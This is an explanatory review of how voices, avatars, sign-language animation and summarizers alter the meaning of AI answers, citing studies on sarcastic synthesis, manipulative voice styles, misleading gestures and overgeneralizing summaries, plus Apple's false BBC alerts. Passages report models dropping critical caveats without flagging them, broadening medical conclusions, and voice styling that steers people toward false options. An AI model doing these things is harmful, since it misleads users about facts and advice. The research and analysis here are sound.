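It makes sense to ask listeners how certain a speaker sounds, even when the speaker is human. In *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011) collected ratings of certainty from speakers and from a panel of listeners, and the two sets of ratings often differed. A person who feels sure can sound hesitant, and the listener acts on the hesitation.

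### Sarcasm in synthesized speech

Li, Zhang and colleagues built a text-to-speech system in which they could vary two cues to sarcasm separately. The semantic cue came from a version of LLaMA 3 that they had fine-tuned on about 28,000 news headlines, many of them from the satirical site *The Onion*. This model turned each sentence into a numerical representation of its possible sarcasm, which the speech synthesizer used as an extra input. For the prosodic cue, the system searched a database of sarcastic comedy lines for the three closest in meaning to the sentence and used their delivery as a guide.

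Thirty listeners heard eight sentences in each version and rated sarcasm and naturalness from 1 to 5. The evaluation also used an automatic sarcasm detector on the audio.

| Version | Sarcasm rating | Naturalness rating | Detector score (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sarcasm cue | 3.2 | 2.6 | 59.9 |
| LLaMA 3 without fine-tuning | 2.6 | 2.0 | 59.0 |
| Semantic cue only | 3.8 | 2.6 | 60.6 |
| Prosodic cue only | 3.7 | 2.6 | 61.6 |
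| Both cues | 3.8 | 2.7 | 62.5 |
| Human recording | 4.5 | 3.8 | 62.3 |

Either cue raised the sarcasm rating by about half a point. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two cues work best together, but only the detector's results support this. Listeners gave the combined version 3.8, the same as the semantic cue alone. The name "semantic" is a little misleading, because that cue changed how the synthesizer spoke without changing the words, so both cues added meaning through delivery.

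The plain version, which sounded flat, already scored 3.2. Perhaps the sentences themselves suggested sarcasm, or perhaps people heard the flat delivery as deadpan. If the delivery was the cause, a TTS module could sound sarcastic without anyone asking for it.

In *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, some of the same researchers (Li, Nayak and Coler, 2026) later varied speaking rate, pitch variation and loudness independently in synthetic speech. Loudness had the most influence on human listeners, whereas an AI model that judged the same audio gave more weight to speaking rate. A developer who relies on such a model to screen for unwanted sarcasm could therefore miss sarcasm that people hear. In the study by Ward and colleagues, however, loudness was among the least informative features, so which cue matters most probably depends on the attitude the listener is judging.

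### Voices that sound surer or warmer than their words

Tone of voice can also change what people believe and choose. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 36 Mandarin speakers, using several styles of female voice from a commercial synthesizer. In the question-answering tasks, the target information was false. Participants either chose between pieces of information or rated how much they trusted a statement.

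| Task and voice style | Neutral voice | Styled voice |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the false option: authoritative | 22.7% | 77.3% |
| Chose the false option: emotional | 27.2% | 81.8% |
| Chose the false option: friendly | 34.8% | 55.9% |
| Trust in a false claim (1–7): emotional | 4.97 | 5.20 |
| Trust in a false claim (1–7): friendly | 4.91 | 4.42 |
| Trust in a false claim (1–7): urgent | 4.78 | 3.85 |

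Tone of voice has very large effects on choice and smaller, mixed effects on trust. This may be partly because a statement in a distinctive voice stands out among neutral ones, so people pick it without finding it much more credible. The friendly voice raised the share of people who chose the false option but lowered trust in a false claim. One participant said it "felt too casual for the context". Another liked the emotional voice when it asked politely, but found it "a little sarcastic and weird" at times.

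The largest effect was in shopping, where an exaggerated authoritative voice raised the share choosing the target product from 2.9% to 61.7%. Zhang and colleagues report this as an increase of more than 2,000%, a figure that is so large mainly because hardly anyone chose the product in the neutral condition. They also adjusted the texts slightly to suit the voices, so the voice was not the only thing that changed.

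The study also does not isolate what makes a voice authoritative. Its authoritative voice was lower in pitch and slower than the neutral one, although faster speech usually sounds more confident. Pitch alone is an unlikely explanation. *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* (2025), a systematic review, found inconclusive results on pitch in three studies of voice assistants in service roles.

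In a study by Chen, Pell and Jiang, human speakers and AI voice clones read the same ten short factual statements in a confident or a doubtful tone, and 40 listeners rated each recording on 16 scales. Voices that sounded more confident were also rated more trustworthy, and this link was about as strong for the AI voices as for the human ones. An increase of one standard deviation in rated confidence went with an increase in trustworthiness of 1.05 points on a seven-point scale for the AI voices and 0.97 points for the human voices. The same listeners gave both ratings, so a general liking for some recordings could have inflated the link.

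There is less evidence about whether a confident-sounding voice changes how certain people think the *information* is. *From Delays to Densities* points out that most studies have instead asked listeners how confident the speaker sounds. These two judgments can differ. For example, a customer might think the bank's assistant sounds unsure and still believe that the transfer will arrive on Friday.

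In *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, Fan and Liu (2025) had two human speakers and a text-to-speech system, Seed-TTS, say each of 20 neutral Mandarin sentences, such as "The package will arrive today", in a happy, sad, angry, fearful and neutral voice. Thirty-eight listeners named the intended emotion correctly 72.65% of the time for the synthetic voice and 79.82% for the human ones, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. For the synthetic voice, they were least accurate on fear, at 61%.

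A standard result called Fano's inequality converts this accuracy into bits. If *e* is the error rate and the five emotions are equally common, the listeners' answers carry at least

$$\log_2 5 - \left[-e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e) + e\log_2 4\right]$$

bits about the intended emotion. That comes to 0.93 bits for the synthetic voice and 1.19 for the human speakers, out of a possible 2.32. The figures are well above the 0.46 bits that Yadavalli and colleagues found in podcasts, probably because the emotions here were deliberate and the recordings of ordinary speech were not. Nearly all the information should have come from the voice, since every sentence appeared in all five emotions. Fan and Liu did vary punctuation and add interjections to get emotional delivery from Seed-TTS, so some of it may have come from the text.

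### Do listeners discount a machine's tone?

People who know they're talking to a machine might ignore how it sounds. Software isn't worried or sure of itself in the way a person is, so its tone seems like poor evidence of anything.

Fan and Liu's second study best supports this view. They played emotional clips to 53 new participants and told about half that every speaker was human and the rest that every speaker was an AI. Both groups heard a mixture of human and AI speakers. Participants who believed they were hearing a human trusted the speaker more, by 1.16 points on a seven-point scale, and were more willing to follow advice, by about 15 points out of 100. The emotion in the voice had no significant effect on whether people followed advice.

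That last result is weaker than it looks. Each participant heard only four clips, and different emotions came with different situations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of tone. Tone did affect trust. Participants trusted happy and neutral clips more than angry ones, and the AI label reduced trust most when the voice was angry, which suggests that they weren't ignoring the supposed AI's tone.

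Listeners may trust a machine less overall, or they may respond less to changes in its tone. Chen, Pell and Jiang found that human voices scored higher than AI voices on trustworthiness and most other scales, but they found little sign that listeners responded less to confidence in an AI voice. Sounding confident raised trustworthiness ratings about as steeply for AI voices as for human ones, and it raised ratings of friendliness and several other qualities more for AI voices.

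One of their results favours the second kind. When they combined the scales into broader dimensions, more expressive human voices were more appealing, but more expressive AI voices were not. Making an assistant livelier may therefore not make it more likeable, but it could still make it sound more certain, which matters more when the answer is wrong.

Schmitt, a researcher whom LSE interviewed about AI voices, attributes this to habits from human conversation, which people bring to anything that sounds human. Schmitt says they may respond to a voice as they would to a person even when they know it's a machine. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the voices influenced participants' choices even though participants could identify the style of a voice with 76% accuracy when asked afterwards.

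If listeners trust a voice less because it sounds artificial, that effect should shrink as synthesis improves. MediaPost reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Voice beat a human recording on tone in a listening comparison, with Elo ratings of 1,146 and 1,034. On the standard Elo scale, that gap means listeners would prefer the synthetic voice about two times in three. Distrust caused by the label "AI" may last longer. A bank that tells callers they're speaking to an AI should expect them to trust it somewhat less, but it shouldn't count on the announcement to cancel out the effect of a confident reading of "The transfer should arrive by Friday."

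## Gesture, gaze and facial expression

An animated character or robot has to do something with its face and body the whole time it speaks. A nod can make "The transfer should arrive by Friday" seem certain, and a shrug can make it seem like a guess.

Movement, like sentence stress, can also help show which part of a sentence a speaker is denying. People often shake their heads or gesture when they say something negative, and *Negation Beyond the Verbal Channel* (2026) describes research in which these movements line up with the part being denied. It also cites work that links gesture to how people resolve ambiguous negatives, such as Hirschberg's sentence about why Bill doesn't drink.

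### How software chooses a movement

The oldest method uses hand-written rules. BEAT, a toolkit from 2001, selects body movements and intonation from the linguistic and contextual features of its input text. The people who write the rules control the result, so they can keep shrugs out of medical answers. *Large Language Models for Virtual Human Gesture Selection* (Ghanad Torshizi, Hensel and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers still use rules in areas such as health, where they want to keep that control. But someone has to anticipate each case. For example, a rule that makes the character shake its head at every "not" would also apply to "Why not?"

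Other systems learn from recordings of people talking. A neural network takes in the speech audio, sometimes with the text and the speaker's identity, and generates the motion without a list of permitted gestures. Its range is limited mainly by what the recorded speakers did. The motion can look natural, but designers have little control over what it conveys, and these networks are poor at gestures with a specific meaning. An unintended tone of voice in the input audio can also carry over into the body language.

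A language model can instead choose gestures by name. It receives the text and whatever the designer tells it about the speaker and the conversation, then returns a gesture and the phrase that should go with it. An animation system then plays the movement. The designer limits the choices twice, first through the gestures listed in the prompt and then through the available animations.

### GPT-4 and a labor leader's hands

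Ghanad Torshizi, Hensel and colleagues tested the language-model method on a speech by the labor activist Elizabeth Shuler. They annotated her hand gestures in six minutes of video, then used 21 of her utterances as examples and 20 to test GPT-4. From the examples, they identified seven kinds of gesture, each defined by an idea. In a "container" gesture, for instance, the hands outline an imaginary box around a collection of things.

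GPT-4 chose gestures for the test utterances under four prompts: one with no guidance, one with the explained list of seven, one with the annotated examples, and one with both. Two experts then judged whether each gesture conveyed Shuler's meaning and suited the context.

With no guidance, GPT-4 produced the most inappropriate gestures and matched the timing of Shuler's gestures least well. It sometimes had the speaker point to herself just because a sentence contained "I" or "we", and it often mimed things in ways that distracted from the speech. The prompt with both kinds of guidance gave the most appropriate gestures at the points where Shuler had gestured, while the prompt with only examples matched the timing best. The prompt with only the list did almost as well overall, so a designer may not need to annotate hours of video. But the test used 20 utterances from one speaker, so the small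 differences among the three guided prompts may not mean much.

GPT-4 also split each utterance into its topic and the new information about it, which linguists call the *rheme*. Of Shuler's 49 gestures, 43 fell within the rheme. This suggests using the rheme to decide when a character should gesture, although if the rheme takes up most of a sentence, most gestures would fall within it by chance.

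In the finished system, GPT-4 returns only a label and a phrase, and the software plays the stored animation for that label. GPT-4 could also describe the hand movements, but the animations already existed, and leaving the descriptions out cut its average response time from at least 6.5 seconds to 1.2 seconds. If GPT-4 returns the label "container" for the phrase "a trust fund", the stored animation determines how large the fund looks.

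A small gesture library rules out the odder mimes, but it can also force a poor choice. None of the seven gestures means "don't". If the system had to pick one for "I don't think you should stop the medication today," it might choose "oscillation", which covers uncertainty and indecision, and the firm advice would then look uncertain.

### When the body and the words disagree

Most gesture software tries to illustrate the words. People often do something else, such as smile while they criticize. In a *verbal-nonverbal mismatch*, the face, gaze, gesture or voice conveys something that the words do not. Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2026), in *When Words and Bodies Disagree*, sort these mismatches by their social function:

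- **Strengthening** is irony that the speaker wants the listener to notice. It can be sarcastic, with contempt behind words of praise, or kind, with affection behind an insult.
- **Mitigating** softens words that the speaker does mean. A warm face makes criticism easier to take, and a lukewarm one plays down a compliment.
- **Leaking** reveals a feeling that the speaker is trying to hide.

They wrote six scenarios and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write another twelve, for a total of three for each type of mismatch. Each scenario has a description of the situation, a short dialogue and a final line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then chose facial movements, gaze, head movements and tone of voice for the final line, given four different amounts of information. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of three, in which it chose a mismatch.

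| Type of mismatch | Example of a final line | Line only | With dialogue | With dialogue and situation | With the type named as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic irony | "Got it, thanks. Just in time." | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Kind irony | "It was a complete disaster from start to finish." | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Mitigated criticism | "We need to work on these grades." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mitigated compliment | "Hearing another one would be fine." | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
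| Negative leakage | "I'm really happy for you." | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Positive leakage | "This is a terrible situation." | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total, out of 18** | | **4** | **12** | **16** | **18** |

Claude chose different gestures and expressions for the line "This was a complete disaster" when it had more context. In an early trial with little more than those words, it proposed a furrowed brow, a slow head shake and slumped shoulders. In the full scenario, a theater director says the line to the lead actor just after a standing ovation, and Claude chose a suppressed smile, a steady gaze and a mock-solemn nod.

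Mitigated criticism was the hardest type. Even when given the dialogue and the situation, Claude chose a mismatch in only one of the three scenarios. An assistant that has to break bad news kindly may therefore look as grim as its words unless a developer asks for warmth.

All 18 scenarios called for a mismatch, so a model that mismatched every time would have scored perfectly. The experiment can't show how often Claude would add irony to a sincere conversation. The counts also rely on Claude's own report of whether its choices matched the words.

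Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella then animated some of these choices on a virtual woman and showed them to viewers. They made two videos of each line with the same words, but the face, gaze and head movements matched the words in only one of them.

In the first study, 49 people saw the two versions side by side and picked the speaker with the more positive attitude. For "Got it, thanks. Just in time," 43 chose the pleasant version over the sarcastic one. For "We need to work on these grades," 46 chose the warm version over the stern one. This format probably exaggerates the influence of body language, because viewers had to choose one video and had nothing else to base the choice on.

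In the second study, 39 people rated each video separately on five-point scales. Body language again changed the emotions they saw in the speaker, and it also changed how they rated the words themselves. The mother's remark about grades scored 2.36 for positive verbal content with stern body language and 3.05 with friendly body language (p = 0.002). The thank-you's rating fell from 4.21 to 3.79 with sarcastic body language. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098), though the paper's discussion describes it as significant. An avatar that smiles while giving a warning could therefore make the warning itself seem milder. It is less clear whether a frown makes good news seem less positive to a similar degree.

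The third study tested whether viewers could tell the kinds of mismatch apart, and found that they noticed a mismatch but were much less sure what it meant. Given no background, 57 people rated how well three statements fitted each video. Agreement that the speaker was "being sarcastic or teasing" rose from 1.98 for the matching version to 2.99 for the sarcastic one, which is only the middle of the scale. Each type of mismatch scored higher on its own statement than the matching versions did. But viewers agreed with the sarcasm statement about as much when the speaker was supposed to be leaking a feeling, and they couldn't reliably pick out the mitigating video.

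The studies used one character and one video per type, with English-speaking participants, so these effects may differ in size for other avatars or cultures. The animation also left out hand gestures, posture and the tone of voice that Claude had proposed, so a fuller performance might have had a stronger effect.

### Mismatches that nobody intended

Every mismatch in these experiments was part of the scenario, so the researchers could compare what viewers understood with what the scene was meant to convey. A rendering module can produce the same smirk or sideways glance unintentionally. Possible sources include random gesture cycles, like those in Mind Companion, and the character's resting face. Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella had to raise their character's eyebrows slightly by hand because the language model chose expressions without accounting for how the face looked at rest. Without such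 a correction, a product whose character has a stern resting face could look displeased in every conversation.

The viewer sees the same thing in either case and is likely to look for a reason. Suppose that one adviser in ten is hiding a doubt, and that people look away three times as often when they are hiding a doubt as when they aren't. These numbers are invented, but they show how the inference works. If *D* means "is hiding a doubt" and *g* means "looks away", then

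$$\frac{P(D \mid g)}{P(\text{not } D \mid g)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(g \mid D)}{P(g \mid \text{not } D)} = \frac{1}{9} \times 3 = \frac{1}{3}$$

so someone who sees a human adviser look away should raise the chance of a hidden doubt from 10% to 25%. If software chooses the avatar's gaze at random, the avatar looks away equally often whether the answer is solid or shaky. The last ratio is then 1, and the chance should stay at 10%. A viewer who relies on habits from human conversation will still arrive at 25%, and may start to wonder whether the advice about the medication is safe to follow.

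An accidental mismatch is also harder to clear up than it would be with a person who seems sarcastic, who can explain what they meant. In a chain of separate modules, the core model receives a transcript that contains its sincere sentence but not the smirk that accompanied it. If the user asks, "Are you making fun of me?", the model will probably generate a denial, and the avatar may deliver it with the same smirk. A developer who reads the transcript won't find the cause there either.

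Users can't tell an accident from a deliberate effect. Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella warn that companies or political campaigns could use their technique to fake sincerity, or to make an agent seem to accidentally reveal a feeling it doesn't have.

### Gestures that people remember as facts

Gestures can also add information that speech leaves out. *Taking the law into your hands* (Kalis, Dargue and Sweller, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people heard "my brother went to the gym" and saw a basketball gesture. A significant number later recalled that the brother had been playing basketball.

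Psychologists have studied this effect in eyewitness interviews, where a false detail can do serious harm. Johnstone, Blades and Martin (2023), in *No gesture too small*, showed 63 children aged five to eight a short video about a girl's gymnastics exam. An interviewer then asked each child 12 questions. She kept her hands still for four, made an accurate gesture with four, and a misleading gesture with four. For example, she mimed a high five while asking how a friend had congratulated the girl, when the friend had hugged her.

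The gestures misled 47 of the 63 children at least once. Of the 21 children who saw the high-five gesture, 14 gave the answer it suggested. A mime of putting on a hat misled ten of 21, but a stroke of the chin to suggest a beard misled only three, and three fingers held low misled none. Across all the questions, large arm movements led children to the suggested wrong answer 41% of the time, compared with 12% for small hand or finger movements. The large and small gestures went with different questions, so the questions may explain some of that gap. The interviewer also repeated a question if a child had missed the gesture, which a busy avatar would not do.

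Children said "I don't know" more often when the interviewer kept her hands still than when she made a misleading gesture. This suggests that some of them used the gesture to fill a gap in their memory.

Misleading gestures influence adults too, though less dramatically. Kalis and colleagues had a man walk into a room and perform small actions, such as sharpening a pencil, in front of 93 university students. They later asked each student 15 questions, five of them with misleading gestures. The gestures misled 42 students at least once, and only seven of the 93 reported noticing any gestures. Of the 46 students told to watch the man closely, 13 gave at least one answer that a gesture had suggested, compared with 29 of the other 47. Students gave these false answers only when they had seen the corresponding gesture, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

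Yet the misleading gestures did not lower overall accuracy. Students answered an average of 2.22 out of five questions correctly with a misleading gesture and 2.27 with none. The misleading gestures probably led people to give a particular wrong answer when they would otherwise have given a different wrong answer or none. Accurate gestures raised the average to 3.24, so gestures can also help people remember.

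These experiments used human interviewers who asked about past events, so they don't show how often an avatar's gestures would mislead people about something new. The gym sentence is closer to that situation. An assistant that says "Take your medicine before bed" and mimes drinking from a glass might make someone think the medicine is a liquid. GPT-4 tended to overuse mimes of this kind when it had no guidance.

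### Signing avatars

For a hearing user, an avatar's facial expressions usually supplement the words. In sign languages, facial expressions and head movements are part of the grammar, so software that leaves them out can reverse a sentence's meaning.

*Implementation and Evaluation of Animation Controls Sufficient for Conveying ASL Facial Expressions* (Kacorri and Huenerfauth, 2014) gives an example from American Sign Language (ASL). A signer makes three signs, written as JOHN LIKE PIZZA. On their own, these mean "John likes pizza." With raised eyebrows and the head tilted forward, they mean "Does John like pizza?" With a headshake and a slightly furrowed brow during LIKE PIZZA, they mean "John doesn't like pizza." The signer can also add the sign NOT, but only the facial expression is required.

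In one study, researchers showed 14 native signers animated stories that contained questions or negations. Each story had two versions with identical hand movements. In one, a recording of a human signer drove the avatar's face, head and torso, and in the other these stayed neutral. Viewers understood significantly less of the neutral version. The researchers wrote comprehension questions whose answers depended on the face, so the result doesn't show how often a neutral face would mislead people in ordinary signing.

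*Evaluating Facial Expressions in American Sign Language Animations for Accessible Online Information* (Kacorri, Lu and Huenerfauth, 2013) included a story in which a school does not offer science classes. The signs are SCHOOL HAVE SCIENCE CLASS, and the face and head express the negation. Without the negation, the avatar's signing means that the classes are available. Facial expression can also work like sentence stress. A frown and a head tilt on "I" in "I didn't order a soda" can imply that somebody else did.

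That study also found that when stories were written in English and translated into ASL, facial expressions improved comprehension only where they conveyed emotion. When a native signer composed the stories in ASL, facial expressions also helped where they conveyed grammar. A company that tests its avatar only on translated English sentences could miss the errors that matter most to signers.

Missing facial movement can also make a sentence unclear. *Evaluation of a Sign Language Avatar on Comprehensibility, User Experience & Acceptability* (Wasserroth, Kojic and colleagues, 2025) tested train announcements in German Sign Language, using an avatar without *mouthing*, the silent lip movements that help to tell some signs apart. Without mouthing, the sign for the city of Hannover is identical to the sign for "blue". The study had only nine participants, who on average understood less than half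 of the sentence parts. Unclear hand shapes and a confusing menu also contributed to the poor comprehension.

Newer systems have only partly closed this gap. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues, 2026) reports that most leading approaches still do not explicitly model facial expression, eyebrow position, head tilt or posture. The system described in *SignRR* (2026) tracks some points on the face but does not capture mouthing or eye movements. If a sign is missing from its dictionary, the system substitutes the entry whose label has the most similar spelling, so with English labels "tablet" could become "table".

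*SignGPT* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes facial expression along with the body and hands. Its system translates a signed question into text, has a separate language model answer it in English, and turns the answer back into signing. A "don't" in the English answer may therefore have to become a headshake.

A common automatic test, *back-translation*, could miss the loss of that headshake. A second model translates the avatar's signing into text, and software compares the result with the original sentence. If the second model processes only the hand movements, JOHN LIKE PIZZA gets the same score with or without the headshake. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues note that back-translation cannot assess facial and head movements, and that researchers have no agreed measure of whether generated signing is comprehensible. They argue that AI is never an adequate replacement for a qualified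 interpreter in a medical consultation.

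## Summaries that omit, broaden or invent

Voices and avatars mostly deliver the core model's words, but a summarizer writes new ones, so it can change a claim outright. Someone who reads the summary on a watch usually doesn't see the original. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a rendered message reports its source as written or openly marks where it differs. A short summary can leave out most of the text and still be faithful, as long as it doesn't claim more than the source did.

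### What a summarizer has to decide

Suppose the core model's answer about the medication now includes a condition: "I don't think you should stop the medication today, unless you've come out in a rash. If you have, stop taking it and call your doctor." A watch app has room for 40 characters, so the summarizer returns "Don't stop the medication today."

The shorter version omits the exception as well as the caution. It is good enough for most people, but it gives someone with a rash the opposite of the core model's advice.

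Whether a cut is safe depends on logic more than on the number of words. A sentence *entails* a shorter one if the shorter one is true in every situation where the original is true. "Your prescription arrived on Tuesday morning" entails "Your prescription arrived," so a summarizer can drop the day without risk. Negation reverses this. "Don't take the tablets with grapefruit juice" does not entail "Don't take the tablets," even though the same kind of detail has gone. Conditions and hedges behave like the grapefruit juice. If *R* means "you have a rash" and *C* means "you should carry on with the medication", then

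$$(\neg R \rightarrow C) \not\models C$$

Shortening "Carry on if there is no rash" to "Carry on" removes a condition, so the original advice doesn't justify the summary. Likewise, "The drug may cause drowsiness" doesn't entail "The drug causes drowsiness." Checking a summary against a character limit doesn't distinguish these cuts from harmless ones.

The summarizer may also have to settle an ambiguity. In "The doctor told the nurse that she should double-check the dose", "she" could be either of them. If the summarizer shortens this to "Nurse to double-check dose" to fit on the watch, it assigns the task to the nurse. A TTS module also has to choose a reading of the sentence about why Bill doesn't drink, but its listener still hears the original words and might notice the other reading.

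A summarizer could flag an omission, for instance by ending with "exceptions apply", but models often don't. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined how cues about a user's preferences change what five language models include in their answers. The cues made all five give less of the information that a decision depended on, and a stored note presenting the user as vulnerable was enough to cause omissions. The models flagged fewer than 30% of the omissions under three of the cues and 43–55% under another. A one-line instruction increased the critical content in the answers of four of the five models. The experiment tested a core model's own answers, so a separate summarizer might do better or worse.

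Lost hedges are also hard for software to detect. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) studied whether a claim's *epistemic stance*, meaning how sure the speaker is and on what grounds, survives when a model compresses a conversation into a stored memory. The automatic check for lost stance caught only about half the cases in which the stance was expressed in open-ended vocabulary, such as "I have a hunch", rather than in a small set of words such as "may". The first ten claims tested showed no effect but a later fifty did, so a developer who tries a summarizer on ten sentences could easily conclude, wrongly, that it preserves hedges. Because the two results differed, the researchers wrote sixty more claims and published their prediction before testing them.

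### Conclusions that grow in the summary

Medical findings come with many conditions like the rash, because a trial tests one dose, for a set number of weeks, in a particular group of patients. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether language models keep such conditions in their summaries. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, of which 4,300 covered abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 covered full clinical articles.

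They then classified the conclusions in each source and each summary. A conclusion counted as generalized if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- reported a result in the present tense
- recommended an action.

A model had overgeneralized if its summary had a generalized conclusion and the source did not. In one case, the source reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. It omitted the dose, the placebo and the 26-week period, and added a conclusion about safety.

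Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained generalized conclusions. The table shows the percentage of summaries of those abstracts that contained a generalized conclusion under three prompts. The first prompt asked only for a summary, the second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
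|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B had overgeneralization rates of 26–73%, depending on the model and prompt, after subtracting the 20% already in the abstracts. Claude models had the lowest rates, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

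Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, and across the study it roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, improved. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but nobody has tested that explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer who adds "be accurate" to a summarizer's prompt has to measure whether the instruction helps.

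Lowering the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, helped more. At temperature 0, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Many consumer apps don't let users change this setting, but a company that builds a summarizer into its product usually can.

For the full articles, the researchers had a human comparison. *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had published expert summaries of the same 100 papers, and these did not differ significantly from the papers themselves. Summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were much more likely to contain a generalized conclusion, with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups:

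$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_{\text{model}}/(1-p_{\text{model}})}{p_{\text{human}}/(1-p_{\text{human}})}$$

The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is true of the odds but not of the percentages. If 20% of the human summaries had a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is a large difference but less than three times as many. The human writers were also experts writing for other experts. University press offices, which have reasons to exaggerate, might have done no better than the models.

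The criteria are fairly strict. Changing "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase" counts as overgeneralizing, even though many readers would take the two sentences the same way. The researchers compared texts and did not ask readers what they understood, so their rates measure changes in wording that could add meaning for a reader. The dulaglutide summary would probably mislead a patient, but some of the tense changes probably wouldn't.

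Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may partly explain why summaries broaden claims. Developers often adjust models according to human ratings, and raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a precise one with qualifications. If so, a summarizer trained on such ratings could remove hedges that the core model was trained to include.

They ran their last tests in March 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The texts included very long documents, groups of news stories and European legislation in 24 languages. Three crowd workers rated each set of summaries without knowing who or what had written them.

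Depending on the model, crowd workers ranked the human summary higher in 66–90% of comparisons. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness on a five-point scale, while GPT and Claude summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than human ones for coherence. The models also compressed the sources less, even though their summaries were less informative. When the five models judged summaries other than their own, they favored the human ones even more often than the crowd workers did.

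The gaps in faithfulness are modest, and the study didn't count overgeneralized conclusions, so it can't show whether the 2025 rates have fallen. The lead in coherence also has a drawback, because readers might check the original after reading a clumsy summary but can't tell from a fluent one that an exception is missing.

Liu and colleagues also distinguish faithfulness to the source from factual accuracy. Human writers sometimes add background that the source lacks, which counts as invention if the summary is checked only against the source. When checked against outside knowledge, the human summaries were more accurate than the models'. In a composite pipeline, though, even a true addition can mislead, because if a summarizer adds a correct fact about a drug to the core model's answer, the person will wrongly attribute that fact to the core model. Besides a shortage of space, safety training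 can also cause changes, by leading a summarizer to alter claims that it classifies as false or harmful.

### Apple and the BBC

In December 2024, the week Apple Intelligence launched on iPhones in the UK, one of its features condensed a group of BBC News notifications into a single alert. The first item read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself." Police had arrested Mangione over the killing of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. He had not shot himself, and the BBC had published no such story. The Daily Beast's *Apple AI sends false BBC message saying Mangione shot himself* reported that the other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were correct. The two accurate items and the BBC's name on the alert probably made the false item easier to believe.

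Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that the same feature had also condensed a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". The headline doesn't entail the summary, since a court can issue a warrant that nobody carries out. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false alerts with the BBC's logo: that Luke Littler had won the final of the world darts championship, before it had taken place, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

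The BBC complained in December, but Apple did not respond until January, according to the Saudi Gazette. Apple then promised an update that would make the role of AI in the summaries clearer. Critics thought this was too little, because labeling a false headline does not correct it. Apple went further that month and switched off summaries for all news and entertainment apps in the test version of its iPhone software, iOS 18.3. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes the company as calling them "temporarily unavailable".

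Apple kept summaries for other apps but changed them. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* describes italic text for summaries, a label marking the feature as still in testing, a warning about mistakes and a way to turn summaries off from the lock screen. Apple brought news summaries back later in 2025 with iOS 26, as an option with a warning that summarizing may change a headline's meaning.

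Journalists rather than a core model wrote the BBC's headlines, but the mechanism is the same. The summarizer receives finished text and a length limit, without the background knowledge the author drew on. It produces new wording that the author never approves, and the product presents that wording under the author's name. If a bank's assistant had written the original messages, the bank would have been in the BBC's position.

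BBC staff and readers could recognize a false headline about a famous case, and the BBC could complain publicly. But in an ordinary chain, the core model receives no copy of the summary. If the watch drops the exception about the rash, the only person who sees the result doesn't know the exception existed.

### Filling gaps with stereotypes

AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) looked for errors that few people would notice, whereas public complaints tend to catch errors about celebrities. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, ran invented texts through the model behind Apple's summaries. This model runs on the device and has about 3 billion *parameters*, the numbers that a model learns in training. The best language models are far larger, so their results are a poor guide to what a phone will do with a notification.

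The largest test used 70,000 scenarios like the doctor and nurse example above, in which a pronoun could refer to more than one person and the people had different professions. A faithful summary would leave the pronoun ambiguous. The summaries assigned it to a specific profession 77% of the time, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes.

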